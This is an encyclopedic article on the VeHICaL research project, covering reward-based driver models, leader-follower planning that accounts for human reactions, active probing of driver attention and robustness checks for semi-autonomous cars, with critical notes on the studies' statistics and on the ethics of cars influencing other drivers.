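# VeHICaL research on driver models, interaction-aware planning and control handoff in semi-autonomous cars

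## The VeHICaL project and its model of a human driver

VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems) was a research project on human cyber-physical systems (h-CPS), which are computer-controlled physical systems that operate together with people. It mainly studied cars that drive themselves part of the time. Such a car and its driver form an h-CPS, as do a drone and its operator. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the project, and Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, led it.

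Engineers have tended to design the controller of such a system separately from its user interface. Seshia (2018), in the project abstract *VeHICaL*, proposed designing the two together, with common mathematical models and requirements for the whole system, so that designers could prove guarantees about its behaviour with a person in the loop. The requirements include the correctness of the automatic controller and quantitative conditions on how control passes between human and machine, on the user interface and on privacy.

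The work had four thrusts:

- formal languages for modelling h-CPS;
- computational techniques for learning, verification and control;
- the design and validation of sensors and human-machine interfaces;
- empirical evaluation in semi-autonomous vehicles.

The investigators came from several disciplines. At Berkeley, Seshia worked with Ruzena Bajcsy (robotics and perception), Björn Hartmann (human-computer interaction), Shankar Sastry and Claire Tomlin (control) and the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths, who later moved to Princeton. Cynthia Sturton of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill brought expertise in security and privacy. Richard Murray led the work at the California Institute of Technology. According to Caltech's *VeHICaL* page, the task there was to extend earlier methods for automatically generating control protocols to cover interactions with humans.

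### Dates, money and credit

TerraSwarm (2016), a research centre whose members also included Seshia and Murray, reported that September that the award was $4.6 million over five years. The original period ran from 1 September 2016 to 31 August 2021. Later project slides give the end date as August 2022 and then August 2023, the second in the undated summary slide *VeHICaL* by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues.

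These dates bear on which results can be credited to the grant. Two papers are central to the group's research on driving. Dorsa Sadigh, then a doctoral student of Seshia and Sastry, wrote both with her supervisors and the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, on planning a car's moves around human reactions, appeared at the Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) conference in June 2016, before the award began. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, on probing drivers to learn whether they are attentive, appeared at the robotics conference IROS in October 2016. Its acknowledgements list other NSF grants, the Office of Naval Research, the Berkeley DeepDrive programme and a fellowship, but not VeHICaL.

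The project still presents both papers as its own. Its slides for the 2017 annual meeting, *VeHICaL* (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2017), list them under "interaction-aware control", one of the first year's results. The project has a stronger claim to *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the journal article that combines and extends the two papers, because its acknowledgements cite the VeHICaL award by number. The two conference papers are better described as earlier work that the group brought to the project and built on. Sadigh finished her PhD in 2017 and became an assistant professor at Stanford.

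### Two places for a human

Sadigh (2017) points out in her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, that a person can interact with an autonomous car from outside or inside it. The person outside drives another car and may slow down or speed up when she sees the autonomous car beside her, depending on what she expects it to do. The research on planning and probing concerns this driver. The research on attention and the handoff of control concerns the person at the wheel of the automated car. A lane-keeping system may steer her back when she drifts, or the car may ask her to take over as the highway ends. In both cases the designer needs a model of what the person will do.

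### The simulated car

Sadigh and her co-authors developed their main driver model in a simple simulator, which shows the road from above and takes input from a steering wheel and pedals. Four numbers describe each car: its position (x, y), its heading ψ and its speed v. The driver, human or automatic, supplies two inputs, steering u₁ and acceleration u₂. The state then changes at these rates:

ẋ = v·cos ψ,  ẏ = v·sin ψ,  ψ̇ = v·u₁,  v̇ = u₂ − μ·v

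The first two equations describe the car moving in the direction it faces. In the third, the turning rate is proportional to both steering and speed, so a stationary car cannot turn. In the last, μ is a friction coefficient, and under a constant positive u₂ the speed levels off at u₂/μ. The model treats the car as a point mass and ignores tyre slip and weight transfer in bends. It is better suited to studying which car yields to which than to studying emergency manoeuvres at the limit of grip.

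### A driver as someone who maximises a reward

The driver model starts from the assumption that people drive as they do because they prefer some situations to others. A reward function expresses those preferences as a score. From here on, x stands for the state of all the cars together, u_H for the human's inputs and u_R for those of the autonomous car, which the papers call the robot. The human's reward at one moment is

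r_H(x, u_R, u_H) = w · φ(x, u_R, u_H)

Here φ is a list of features, numbers that describe the situation, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results". Sadigh chose five features by hand:

- **Road edges:** a term proportional to exp(−c·d²), where d is the distance to the edge and c a scaling constant. It peaks at the edge and fades quickly away from it.
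- **Lane centre:** a term of the same shape for the distance to the middle of the lane.
- **Speed:** (v − v_max)², the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit.
- **Heading:** a measure of how well the car's heading lines up with the road.
- **Other cars:** a bump-shaped Gaussian function of the distance between the two cars. The bump is longer along the other car's heading than across it, so a given gap counts for more in front of or behind that car than beside it.

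A driver avoids features with negative weights and seeks those with positive weights. In the model, all drivers share the same features and differ only in their weights.

Nobody can observe w directly. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers it from examples of behaviour, by asking which weights would make the observed driving a sensible choice. Real driving is never perfectly optimal, so the inference needs a rule for imperfect choices. Sadigh used the principle of maximum entropy, under which trajectories with a higher reward are exponentially more likely. If R_H is the sum of r_H over all the steps of a trajectory that starts in state x₀, then

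P(u_H | x₀, w) = exp(R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x₀, u_R, ũ)) dũ

The integral runs over every sequence of inputs ũ that the human could have chosen, and it makes the probabilities add up to one.

An invented example with only two possible trajectories shows how the rule works. A driver comes up behind a slower car and can either brake (A) or keep her speed and pass close by (B). The only features that matter are the speed gap (weight −1) and closeness to the other car (weight −4). Over the whole trajectory, braking gives a total speed gap of 1.0 and a total closeness of 0.1, while keeping speed gives 0 and 0.6.

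| | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake | −1.0 − 0.4 = −1.4 | 0.247 | 73% |
| B: keep speed | 0 − 2.4 = −2.4 | 0.091 | 27% |

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, which is 1.0 here. Adding the same amount to both rewards would not change them, but doubling all the weights would double the difference and make the driver more predictable.

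Fitting reverses this calculation by searching for the w that makes the recorded driving as a whole most probable. Suppose the recorded driver braked. A closeness weight of −6 would raise the probability of braking to 88%, and a weight of −1 would lower it to 38%, so her choice is evidence for the stronger aversion. Because steering and acceleration are continuous, the calculation involves an integral over infinitely many alternatives, which is hard to solve. Sadigh therefore used a method by Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun that approximates the reward near each recorded trajectory. This method requires the demonstration only to be better than similar ways of driving, not the best of all.

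The demonstrations came from a single driver, who drove in the simulator among several autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes. This is limited data for a model of drivers in general, because it reflects one person's habits and includes no cars that responded to her. Sadigh argues that the model is good enough because a planner that relied on it produced manoeuvres that people could interpret and that moved other drivers in the intended direction. That result is evidence that the weights are roughly right for those manoeuvres, but it is little evidence of how accurately they predict any one person's driving.

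### Planning a few steps ahead

The autonomous car has its own reward function, r_R, with terms for objectives such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and reaching its goal. It chooses its inputs by model predictive control (MPC). From the current state, the planner searches for the sequence of N inputs that yields the highest total reward over the next N steps. The car carries out only the first input, and the planner then searches again from the new state.

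Sadigh gives two reasons for this design. Computing a complete policy, which would specify the right action for every possible state, is intractable for a system this complex, and a car's sensors have a limited range anyway. The planner evaluates only the next N steps, so it assigns no value to a manoeuvre whose benefit comes only after that. Sadigh lists a longer horizon among the things that a car on a real road would need.

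Because r_R depends on what the human does, the planner also has to predict u_H for each plan it evaluates. It does this using the fitted reward function. The maximum-entropy rule treats the driver as noisy while the weights are being learned, but the 2016 planner simplifies the prediction to the single sequence of human inputs with the highest reward. In the example above, it would predict that the driver brakes and ignore the 27% chance that she does not.

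### An earlier model built from probabilities

The group had tried a different approach two years before the award. In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues recorded what drivers did in a given situation and treated the frequencies as probabilities, without assuming anything about what drivers want.

The subjects drove four courses in CarSim, a commercial car simulator, while a Microsoft Kinect camera tracked their wrists, elbows and shoulders. A phone application prompted them to answer calls or texts as a distraction. The researchers first grouped the recordings into 50 clusters by the road ahead over the next four seconds, then split each cluster into three by the driver's posture over the previous two seconds. For each of the 150 resulting situations, they used the steering recorded over the next 1.2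 seconds to produce a set of predicted trajectories. They used the share of trajectories that stayed in the lane, changed lane or drifted off the road as the probability of each outcome.

These outcomes, linked along a stretch of road, form a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one to the next. Since the probabilities came from limited data, the researchers replaced each one with a range. In the simpler version, a measured probability p at confidence level C becomes the interval from C·p to (2 − C)·p, so 40% at a confidence of 0.95 becomes 38% to 42%. The other version derives the range from the statistical likelihood of the data and gave less pessimistic results. The researchers then used a model checker, a program that determines by exhaustive calculation whether a model has a given property, to compute the highest and lowest probability of events such as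 leaving the road or finishing the stretch without braking.

In the model, all three subjects whose results the paper reports were more likely to leave the road when distracted, by amounts that varied from person to person. An obstacle in the lane also raised this probability for all three. The model reflected individual habits too. One subject often ended up in the left lane, and another rarely braked. These probabilities follow exactly from the model, but Sadigh and colleagues did not compare them with how often the same people left the road on a new drive.

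The two models suit different purposes. The 2014 model uses the driver's posture and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, which makes it useful for monitoring the person inside the car. But it can only reproduce responses to situations like those in its data. A reward function can be used to predict the response to any move the autonomous car might consider, including moves no one has recorded, provided the driver acts on something like that reward.

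### Learning the reward from comparisons

Rewards learned from demonstrations reflect how people drive, which may differ from how they would like a car to drive. Some informative situations, such as a choice between two bad outcomes, also rarely occur in ordinary driving data. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) replaced demonstrations with comparisons. The person sees two trajectories that begin in the same state and face the same behaviour from the other car, and says which she prefers. Seshia also lists this paper among the project's publications.

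The probability of an answer follows the rule from the braking example. If Φ_A and Φ_B are the features of each trajectory added up over its length, then

P(prefers A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (Φ_A − Φ_B)))

The algorithm starts by treating all weight vectors of length at most one as equally likely. Each answer lowers the probability of weights inconsistent with it but doesn't rule them out, because people sometimes answer carelessly. The algorithm then constructs the next pair of trajectories so that even the less informative of the two answers would remove as much of the remaining probability as possible, which in effect means asking the question whose answer it can least predict.

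Sadigh proves in her dissertation that, with ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible adaptive strategy, this strategy removes at least 1 − ε of what the best one would. About three times as many questions are therefore enough to reach 95%. The proof does not account for errors from sampling or from the search for the best question, both of which occur in practice.

She first tested the method on a simulated user with known weights for the five driving features. It came closer to the true weights than a version that did not select questions by how informative they were, and a version that picked questions from a ready-made set. The advantage over the ready-made set disappeared when the questions no longer had to correspond to trajectories a car could drive. This suggests that constructing questions from scratch helps mainly because drivable trajectories are hard to search.

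The trial with real people was less conclusive. Each participant answered ten questions, which adjusted a common starting estimate of the weights, and then rated the resulting driving on a seven-point scale. Participants preferred it to driving based on altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the trial did not show that the method can capture individual taste. Sadigh attributes this to the limited features and the simulator. Starting everyone from the same estimate and adjusting it with only ten answers may also have contributed.

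## Planning a car's moves around how a human driver will react

A conventional planner for an autonomous car first predicts where other drivers will go, then finds a path that avoids them. It treats those drivers as moving obstacles whose motion does not depend on what the car does. When a gap will open only if someone makes room, the planner predicts that it will stay closed, so the car waits, sometimes indefinitely. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. Sadigh and colleagues described such driving as defensive and opaque, since a car that only keeps clear of people gives them few clues about what it is trying to do.

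Their 2016 RSS paper is based on the fact that a car's actions change what other drivers do. On a poster about the work, they compare a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind her with one whose planner predicts that she will brake, so it merges ahead of her.

### The problem as a game

In her dissertation, Sadigh describes the full problem as a game between two players, the human H and the autonomous car R. At each step, both can see the physical state x and choose their inputs. Each player's reward function has parameters, θ_H or θ_R, that the other cannot see, so each has to infer the other's parameters from the other's actions while the other does the same.

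The standard solution to such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. Sadigh gives two reasons for not looking for one. First, finding an equilibrium takes too much computation even when there are only finitely many states and actions, and she knew of no method for continuous ones such as steering and acceleration. Second, people do not solve games in everyday tasks, so the car might predict other drivers badly even with unlimited computing power. There may also be several equilibria, such as one in which the car goes first and another in which the human does, and it is not clear which the planner should assume.

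### The best-response assumption

Sadigh simplifies the game by fitting the human's reward function in advance and planning only N steps ahead, by MPC. Her most drastic simplification concerns the human's reasoning. She assumes that the human extrapolates the car's plan from its recent movements, takes that plan as fixed and chooses her best response to it, without trying to influence the car in return. She then assumes that the extrapolation is exactly right. If u_R and u_H now stand for whole sequences of N inputs, the human's response is

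u_H*(x₀, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

and the car chooses

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R))

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game, with the car as leader. Control engineers would call it an underactuated system, because the car controls its own inputs directly but the human driver's only through the driver's reactions. Sadigh accepts that the model would not work well against an adversary, but defends it for ordinary driving because a person can extrapolate another car's course over a short enough horizon.

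### Calculating the human's reaction

The planner improves a candidate plan by adjusting it in whichever direction raises R_R. To find that direction, it needs the derivative of R_R with respect to the car's inputs:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)·(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The term ∂R_R/∂u_R is the direct effect of the car's action. The product after it is the effect that passes through the human. Its last factor, the change in her response when the car changes its plan, is hard to obtain because u_H* comes from an optimisation and has no explicit formula.

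Sadigh obtains it by implicit differentiation. At the human's best response, no small change in her inputs would raise her reward, so ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0. This is true for every plan the car might choose, so the expression must stay at zero as u_R varies. Differentiating it with respect to u_R gives

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)·(∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

and therefore

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

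The bracket measures how sharply the human's reward falls when she departs from her best response. The other factor measures how far the car's action shifts her incentives. The derivation assumes that her reward is smooth and her inputs have no limits, so the formula could predict that a driver who is already braking as hard as she can will brake harder.

An invented case with one number for each player shows the calculation. Let

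R_H = −(u_H − 1)² − (u_H + u_R)²

The human driver wants her input, u_H, to be 1, but she also wants it to cancel out the car's input, u_R. Setting the derivative −2(u_H − 1) − 2(u_H + u_R) to zero gives u_H* = (1 − u_R)/2. The slope is −0.5, so she reduces her input by half a unit for every unit the car adds. The general formula gives the same slope, since the second derivative is −4, the mixed derivative is −2, and −(−4)⁻¹·(−2) = −0.5.

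Let the car's reward be R_R = −u_R² − u_H², which is higher when the inputs are closer to zero. A planner that took the human's input as fixed would choose u_R = 0. She would respond with u_H = 0.5, and the car's reward would be −0.25. When the planner includes her reaction, the derivative of R_R is −2u_R + u_H, which is zero at u_R = 0.2 and u_H = 0.4. The reward rises to −0.20, because the car's own input lowers it by 0.04 but the reduction in her input raises it by 0.09.

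For real trajectories the planner uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, and runs in close to real time. The search is local, so it can miss a good plan that is very different from the one it started with.

### The study with drivers

Sadigh tested the planner in the group's simulator with ten people, eight men and two women, who had all held a licence for at least two years. In the control condition, the car's reward resembled the one fitted to the human driver, with terms for avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the experimental conditions, the researchers added a term for the action they wanted the human to take.

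| Added reward | What the car did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low human speed (minus her speed squared) | Merged in front of her | Lower squared speed, F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Human further left, or further right | Blocked two lanes, leaving a third open | Shift in the intended direction, F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Human crossing an intersection first | Backed up slightly | More people went first, χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

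The optimiser found the merging, blocking and reversing manoeuvres from the reward and the driver model, without anyone programming them. The car also merged ahead when it was rewarded only for reaching its own goal sooner.

Sadigh compared the participants with a simulated driver who followed the model exactly. The participants moved in the predicted direction but did not match the simulated driver. The mismatch matters most for avoiding a collision, which depends on exactly where the other car will be.

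The large test statistics come from repeated trials. A comparison of ten people's averages in two conditions would have 9 degrees of freedom for error, whereas the speed test has 160. The result is strong evidence that the manoeuvre slowed these ten drivers in this simulator, but much weaker evidence of how the effect varies across drivers in general, because another trial with the same person reveals little about anyone else. The study also compared two rewards, so it shows that a car can produce an effect that its designers ask for. Whether this kind of planning improves driving is a separate question, on which *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that a car using the model was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle.

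### Can the other driver foresee the plan?

Sadigh, Sastry and Dragan, who helped create the planner, later criticised its central assumption in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), written with Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues. They objected that it makes the human a pure follower who accommodates whatever the car intends. The driver would also have to know the car's future path, which they considered hardly realistic except over very short horizons. Shortening the horizon makes the assumption more plausible but the car more short-sighted.

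In simulations, they extended the horizon of a planner of the 2016 type to two seconds and placed the car behind a driver who held a slow, constant speed. At every step the planner predicted that she would accelerate out of the way. She never did, and the car had to brake abruptly.

Their alternative splits the problem in two. A strategic planner plans five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified description of the situation that includes the distance between the cars, their relative speed and their positions across the lanes. At each step, the simulated human responds with some randomness to the car's current action, without knowing its later ones. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the five seconds to compute how valuable each situation is to the car. A tactical planner then works out the detailed steering and acceleration for the next half second. When scoring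 each option, it adds the strategic value of the situation the car would be in at the end of that half second.

In simulation, this car overtook a human-driven car and merged in front of it where the tactical planner alone gave up. When the researchers restored the 2016 influence term to the tactical planner, the car tried to merge before it had finished overtaking, and the two cars collided. In other situations the term made no difference, so they left it out. The collision is a warning about the assumption, but the human was simulated throughout, and the hybrid's strategic value already favoured getting ahead. The paper's funding acknowledgements do not include the project's grant.

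A driver may also misjudge what kind of car she is facing. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) examines leader-follower games in which the follower has to infer the leader's strategy from experience. In its intersection experiment, a participant earns 2 points by stopping for a car that stops, 0 by stopping for one that proceeds, and 1 by proceeding whatever the car does. If she knows that the car stops slightly more than half the time, she does better by stopping, and the car can exploit this by proceeding almost half the time. But a few encounters would hardly let her distinguish 51% from 49%. If she wrongly decides to proceed and the car does too, the car has to make an emergency stop and loses 8 points. A car that depends on people's predictions may therefore do better with a more recognisable strategy, even one that would score lower against a driver who already knew it.

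### More than one human driver

The 2016 planner considers only one human. Sadigh calls this a bigger limitation than the simple simulator and the short horizon, because it is unclear how to model several people reacting to one another. The hierarchical planner does not solve the problem either, since its computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), which Sadigh co-wrote, each autonomous car accounts for its influence on one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. This keeps the calculation manageable but ignores chain reactions, such as a driver braking for the autonomous car and forcing the driver behind her to swerve.

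### Influence, manipulation and courtesy

The same paper acknowledges that a car maximising its own reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver. All driving involves some influence on others, and in the intersection scenario the car used that influence to let the human go first. The car's behaviour in the slowing scenario is harder to defend, because it cut in on the human driver just to slow her down.

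Suppose the human in the earlier example cares k times as much about making the two inputs cancel out. Her response then has a slope of −k/(1 + k), which is −0.5 for k = 1 and −0.75 for k = 3. The more a driver cares about avoiding conflict, the more she yields, and a self-interested car can exploit this. Better predictions would not solve the problem. The hierarchical planner had a more realistic model of the human, but it still approached a slower driver from behind to pressure her into changing lanes, a strategy that Fisac and colleagues themselves call "tailgating".

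*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) presents influencing human drivers as a way to make driving safer and more efficient, and extends the idea to reducing congestion. Fisac and colleagues respond to the criticism that such a car is aggressive by saying that its behaviour depends on the objective its designers give it. This is true, but it leaves designers to decide how much another driver's inconvenience should count.

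Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, offer one answer. They work with costs, which the car minimises, and add a courtesy term to the car's own cost:

total cost = C_self + λ · max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_H is the human's cost under the car's plan, C_alt is her cost in an alternative situation and λ sets the importance of courtesy. The courtesy term penalizes the car for making her worse off than in the alternative but doesn't reward it for making her better off. In simulated lane changes, a higher λ led the car to leave a larger gap, or to merge behind the human if she was driving faster. The term also helped reproduce real drivers' trajectories from NGSIM, a dataset of recorded traffic.

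Choosing which alternative to compare the car's behavior with is itself an ethical decision. The researchers considered three alternatives, in which the car is absent, does everything it can to help the human driver, or carries on as before. When a driver wanted to turn right in front of the approaching car, the car yielded under the first two alternatives. Under the third, it went first, because the driver would have had to wait anyway.

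A car can be courteous without doing worse itself. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) studied two cars that start side by side and have to swap lanes before the road ends. Their planner maximises a joint reward, α·R_R + (1 − α)·R_H, where α is a "selfishness factor". They recruited 21 people, kept the 19 with a driving licence and recorded 325 trials. The table gives the share of trials in which each car failed to reach its lane.

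| α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's car | 15.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Autonomous car | 52.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

Both did best at α = 0.6. The human drivers also merged significantly faster at that setting than with a fully selfish car. At α = 0, the car had no preference for its own lane and wandered, and participants rated it the least considerate. With about 54 trials per setting, the difference between 2.1% and 6.7% is only a few failed merges.

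The selfish setting is an imperfect stand-in for the 2016 planner, although Bansal and colleagues present the two as equivalent for this task. They attribute the selfish car's poor results to its false assumption that the human plans for the car's goal. In Sadigh's model, the human pursues her own goal. The study therefore supports giving weight to both drivers' goals, but is weaker evidence against the 2016 method.

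These remedies protect the driver the car is dealing with. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado et al. (2023) raise the wider concern that driving assistance might interfere with the norms of give and take people use to settle such encounters, and could affect how they treat others who were never involved. A courtesy term calculated for one encounter would not measure these effects.

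### Planners in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the leader-follower formulation. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out the same pair of equations and notes that solving one optimisation inside another is difficult. Other researchers have replaced the reward-maximising model of the human driver with one trained on large amounts of recorded driving.

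*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner, a form of MPC, that samples many random variations of the car's current plan. For each variation, a neural network called SMART generates several possible futures for all the surrounding vehicles, one step at a time. The planner scores each plan by its average penalty and collision risk over those futures, then combines the plans, giving the most weight to those with the lowest penalties.

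This addresses several objections to the 2016 planner. Each predicted movement depends only on what the car has already done in the simulated future, so the other drivers do not need to foresee its plan. The network handles several vehicles at once, and the planner still counts a future in which nobody yields against a risky plan. Mustafa and colleagues warn that simpler planners that also predict other drivers' reactions to each candidate plan can become too aggressive, because they implicitly expect others to give way. In closed-loop simulation, where the other vehicles respond as the car drives, their own planner was safer and more efficient than planners that predict first and plan afterwards. It is less certain to work as well among real people, who may not react to a driverless car as they do to one another.

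### Driverless cars among human drivers

Evidence from public roads is less systematic, and much of it comes from news reports of failures. By August 2026, Waymo was running driverless taxis in 15 US cities and adding more. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reported that its cars kept meeting situations they had no script to handle. In November, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) described a video from San Francisco of a Waymo trying to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's cars from freeways that month after several incidents. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reported that Waymo then issued a recall, in the form of a software update, over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic.

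These cases involve a kind of interaction that the 2016 driver model cannot represent. A planner with only that model's five features would treat a police car slowing down to hold back traffic as an ordinary slow car to overtake. The cases do not show how Waymo's planner models other drivers, or how well its cars handle an ordinary merge.

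## Probing drivers for attention, and testing errors in the driver model

The planner described so far uses one reward function for every driver. But some drivers brake when a car edges into their lane and others keep going, and a driver who usually brakes may not do so while looking at her phone. A merge that is safe in front of a driver who brakes could cause a collision with one who doesn't. The group therefore worked on ways for the car to estimate during the encounter what kind of driver it faces, and for its designers to check in advance how large an error in the driver model would lead to a crash.

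### Updating a belief about the driver

In their 2016 IROS paper, Sadigh and colleagues gave the human's reward function a parameter θ, her internal state, which the car cannot observe. It could stand for her driving style, her goal or her attention. In the experiments it had two values, attentive and distracted. The car holds a belief b(θ), a probability for each value, and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever it observes the human's action:

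b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)

Here b′ is the new belief, and ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to one. The last factor comes from applying the maximum-entropy rule to the reward function for that θ.

Suppose the car starts out 50% sure that a human driver is attentive, and nudges towards her lane. If attentive drivers brake with probability 0.8 and distracted ones with probability 0.2, seeing her brake makes the car 80% sure. If the car stays in its lane instead, she has little to react to, and the two probabilities might be, say, 0.55 and 0.45. Seeing her brake would then make the car only 55% sure, and it would have to see her brake seven times in a row to reach 80%.

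### A reward for information

To make the car seek out informative reactions, the planner needs a measure of uncertainty. Sadigh used entropy:

entropy(b) = −Σ b(θ) · ln b(θ)

With two types, entropy is highest at 50/50, where it is 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and zero when the car is certain. The planner adds the expected fall in entropy to the ordinary driving reward:

r = r_R + λ · (entropy(b) − entropy(b′))

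In Sadigh's dissertation, a larger λ therefore means more probing. The IROS paper puts λ on the driving reward instead, so there a larger λ means less probing.

In the example, the nudge leaves the car with an 80/20 belief whichever way the human reacts. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.500, an information gain of about 0.19, compared with about 0.005 for staying in lane. With λ = 1, the planner would choose the nudge if it reduced the driving reward by less than about 0.19.

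The planner works this out by MPC. For each θ, it predicts the human's best response to a candidate plan, as in the previous section, and computes the belief the car would then hold. It averages the entropies of these beliefs, weighted by the current belief. Using only one predicted reaction per type ignores the chance that a driver reacts differently, so it can overestimate the value of further probing. In the example, a second nudge from an 80/20 belief would gain 0.13 nats on average, but this approximation gives 0.18.

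### Why this does not solve the full problem

Driving next to someone whose internal state θ is hidden is a POMDP. Its state combines θ with the positions and speeds of the cars, and the human's actions serve as observations of θ. An exact solution would probe only when the expected improvement in the car's later driving outweighed the probe's immediate drawbacks. Solving such a problem with continuous states and actions is intractable. Earlier researchers mostly planned with the current belief and updated it passively, so their planners could not deliberately gather information.

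Sadigh restored that ability by rewarding information directly, but the reward is the same whether or not the car can use the information. A car with no reason to change lanes would still gain 0.19λ by testing the driver next to it. Sadigh chose λ by experiment, and she and her colleagues claim only that the method estimates the internal state better, not that it solves the POMDP better. The later journal article, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, also analyzes the car's actual driving reward and reports that active estimation improves efficiency as well.

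### The study with attentive and distracted drivers

The researchers tested probing in three situations. On a highway, the car nudged into the human's lane or braked in front of her, and at an intersection it inched forward. For comparison, a passive version of the car planned only to avoid collisions and updated its belief from whatever the human did. With simulated drivers who followed the model exactly, probing gave the more accurate belief in every situation, while the passive car sometimes picked the wrong driver type.

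Eight people aged 21 to 26, six men and two women, then drove in the simulator. Each encountered both the active and the passive car, once while watching the road and once while playing a phone game. On average, the car assigned a probability of .66 to "attentive" when drivers were attentive and .34 when they were distracted.

Those averages combine the active and passive conditions, so they do not measure the benefit of probing. The evidence for that benefit is a statistical interaction in which probing widened the gap between attentive and distracted drivers in the probability of "attentive". Follow-up comparisons showed that probing raised this probability for attentive drivers and lowered it for distracted ones. The drivers' movements fit this result. Attentive drivers kept a larger distance from a car that nudged or braked in front of them, and tended to stop at the intersection when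 the car inched forward. The two groups drove much more alike with the passive car.

The test statistics, F = 3080.3 for the main difference and F = 1444.8 for the interaction, are far too large to take at face value. If the first came from eight drivers' averages, the difference between .66 and .34 would have a standard deviation of only about 0.016 across drivers, which is hard to believe. The analysis included time as a covariate, so it probably has the same problem as the earlier study of the planner, treating repeated measurements from each drive as independent even though the car computes each belief from the one before. Probing helped in all three situations, which is better evidence than the F values, but this result still comes from eight young drivers.

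### What two driver types leave out

Sadigh built the distracted-driver model by taking the weights learned from ordinary driving and lowering the collision-avoidance weight by hand, without fitting the model to data from distracted drivers. The result describes someone who cares less about crashing, whereas a driver looking at a phone may care just as much but notice the other car late and then brake hard. The car could also classify an attentive driver who refuses to give way as distracted, because it divides all its probability between the attentive and distracted types. Sadigh planned to derive driver types by automatically clustering data from many drivers.

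The update also treats θ as fixed. If the driver braked three times in a row, the car in the example would put the probability that she was attentive at 98%. If she then picked up her phone, she would have to ignore three nudges to bring that probability back to 50%. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that the probe itself may change θ, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive.

Safety is a harder problem, because braking in front of a driver reveals whether she is paying attention only if a distracted driver would fail to keep her distance. In the study, the active car adapted to distracted drivers by returning to its own lane, braking less or backing away from the intersection. But Sadigh reports in her dissertation that the ordinary driving reward was not enough to keep the car safe. In some experiments the active car came dangerously close to the human's car or collided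 with it, and in others it left the road.

The researchers also did not ask whether people would accept being probed. Some probes may be welcome. In a simulation where the car had to find out whether a driver wanted to merge, it slowed down and moved aside to make room. The driver merged sooner than she did with a passive car, although the car was not rewarded for helping her.

### Searching for a driver who causes a crash

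Real drivers will differ from every type a designer includes. In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) studied how far a driver's true reward can differ from the learned one before the car's plan becomes unsafe. They presented the work in 2018 and acknowledged the VeHICaL grant in the paper.

Let R_H be the learned reward for a whole trajectory and R_true the driver's real one, which may contain features the designers never thought of. The method assumes that the two never differ by as much as δ:

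|R_H − R_true| < δ for every trajectory

The car first makes its plan, u_R*, using the learned model. The algorithm then searches for the human actions that give the car the lowest reward, considering only actions that are optimal under some R_true within the bound. If those actions cause a collision, the search has falsified the claim that the plan is safe.

Searching through every possible reward function is impractical, but Sadigh and her co-authors prove that a single constraint on the human's actions is equivalent:

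R_H(x₀, u_R*, u_H) > R_H* − 2δ

R_H* is the learned reward of the response that the car predicts. The factor of two arises because the model may undervalue the dangerous trajectory by almost δ and overvalue the predicted one by almost δ. Conversely, for any actions that meet the constraint, adding δ to their reward and subtracting δ from all others gives a reward function that makes them the best choice.

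In the braking example from the first section, the two rewards differ by 1.0, so once δ exceeded 0.5, the search would have to consider a driver who keeps her speed.

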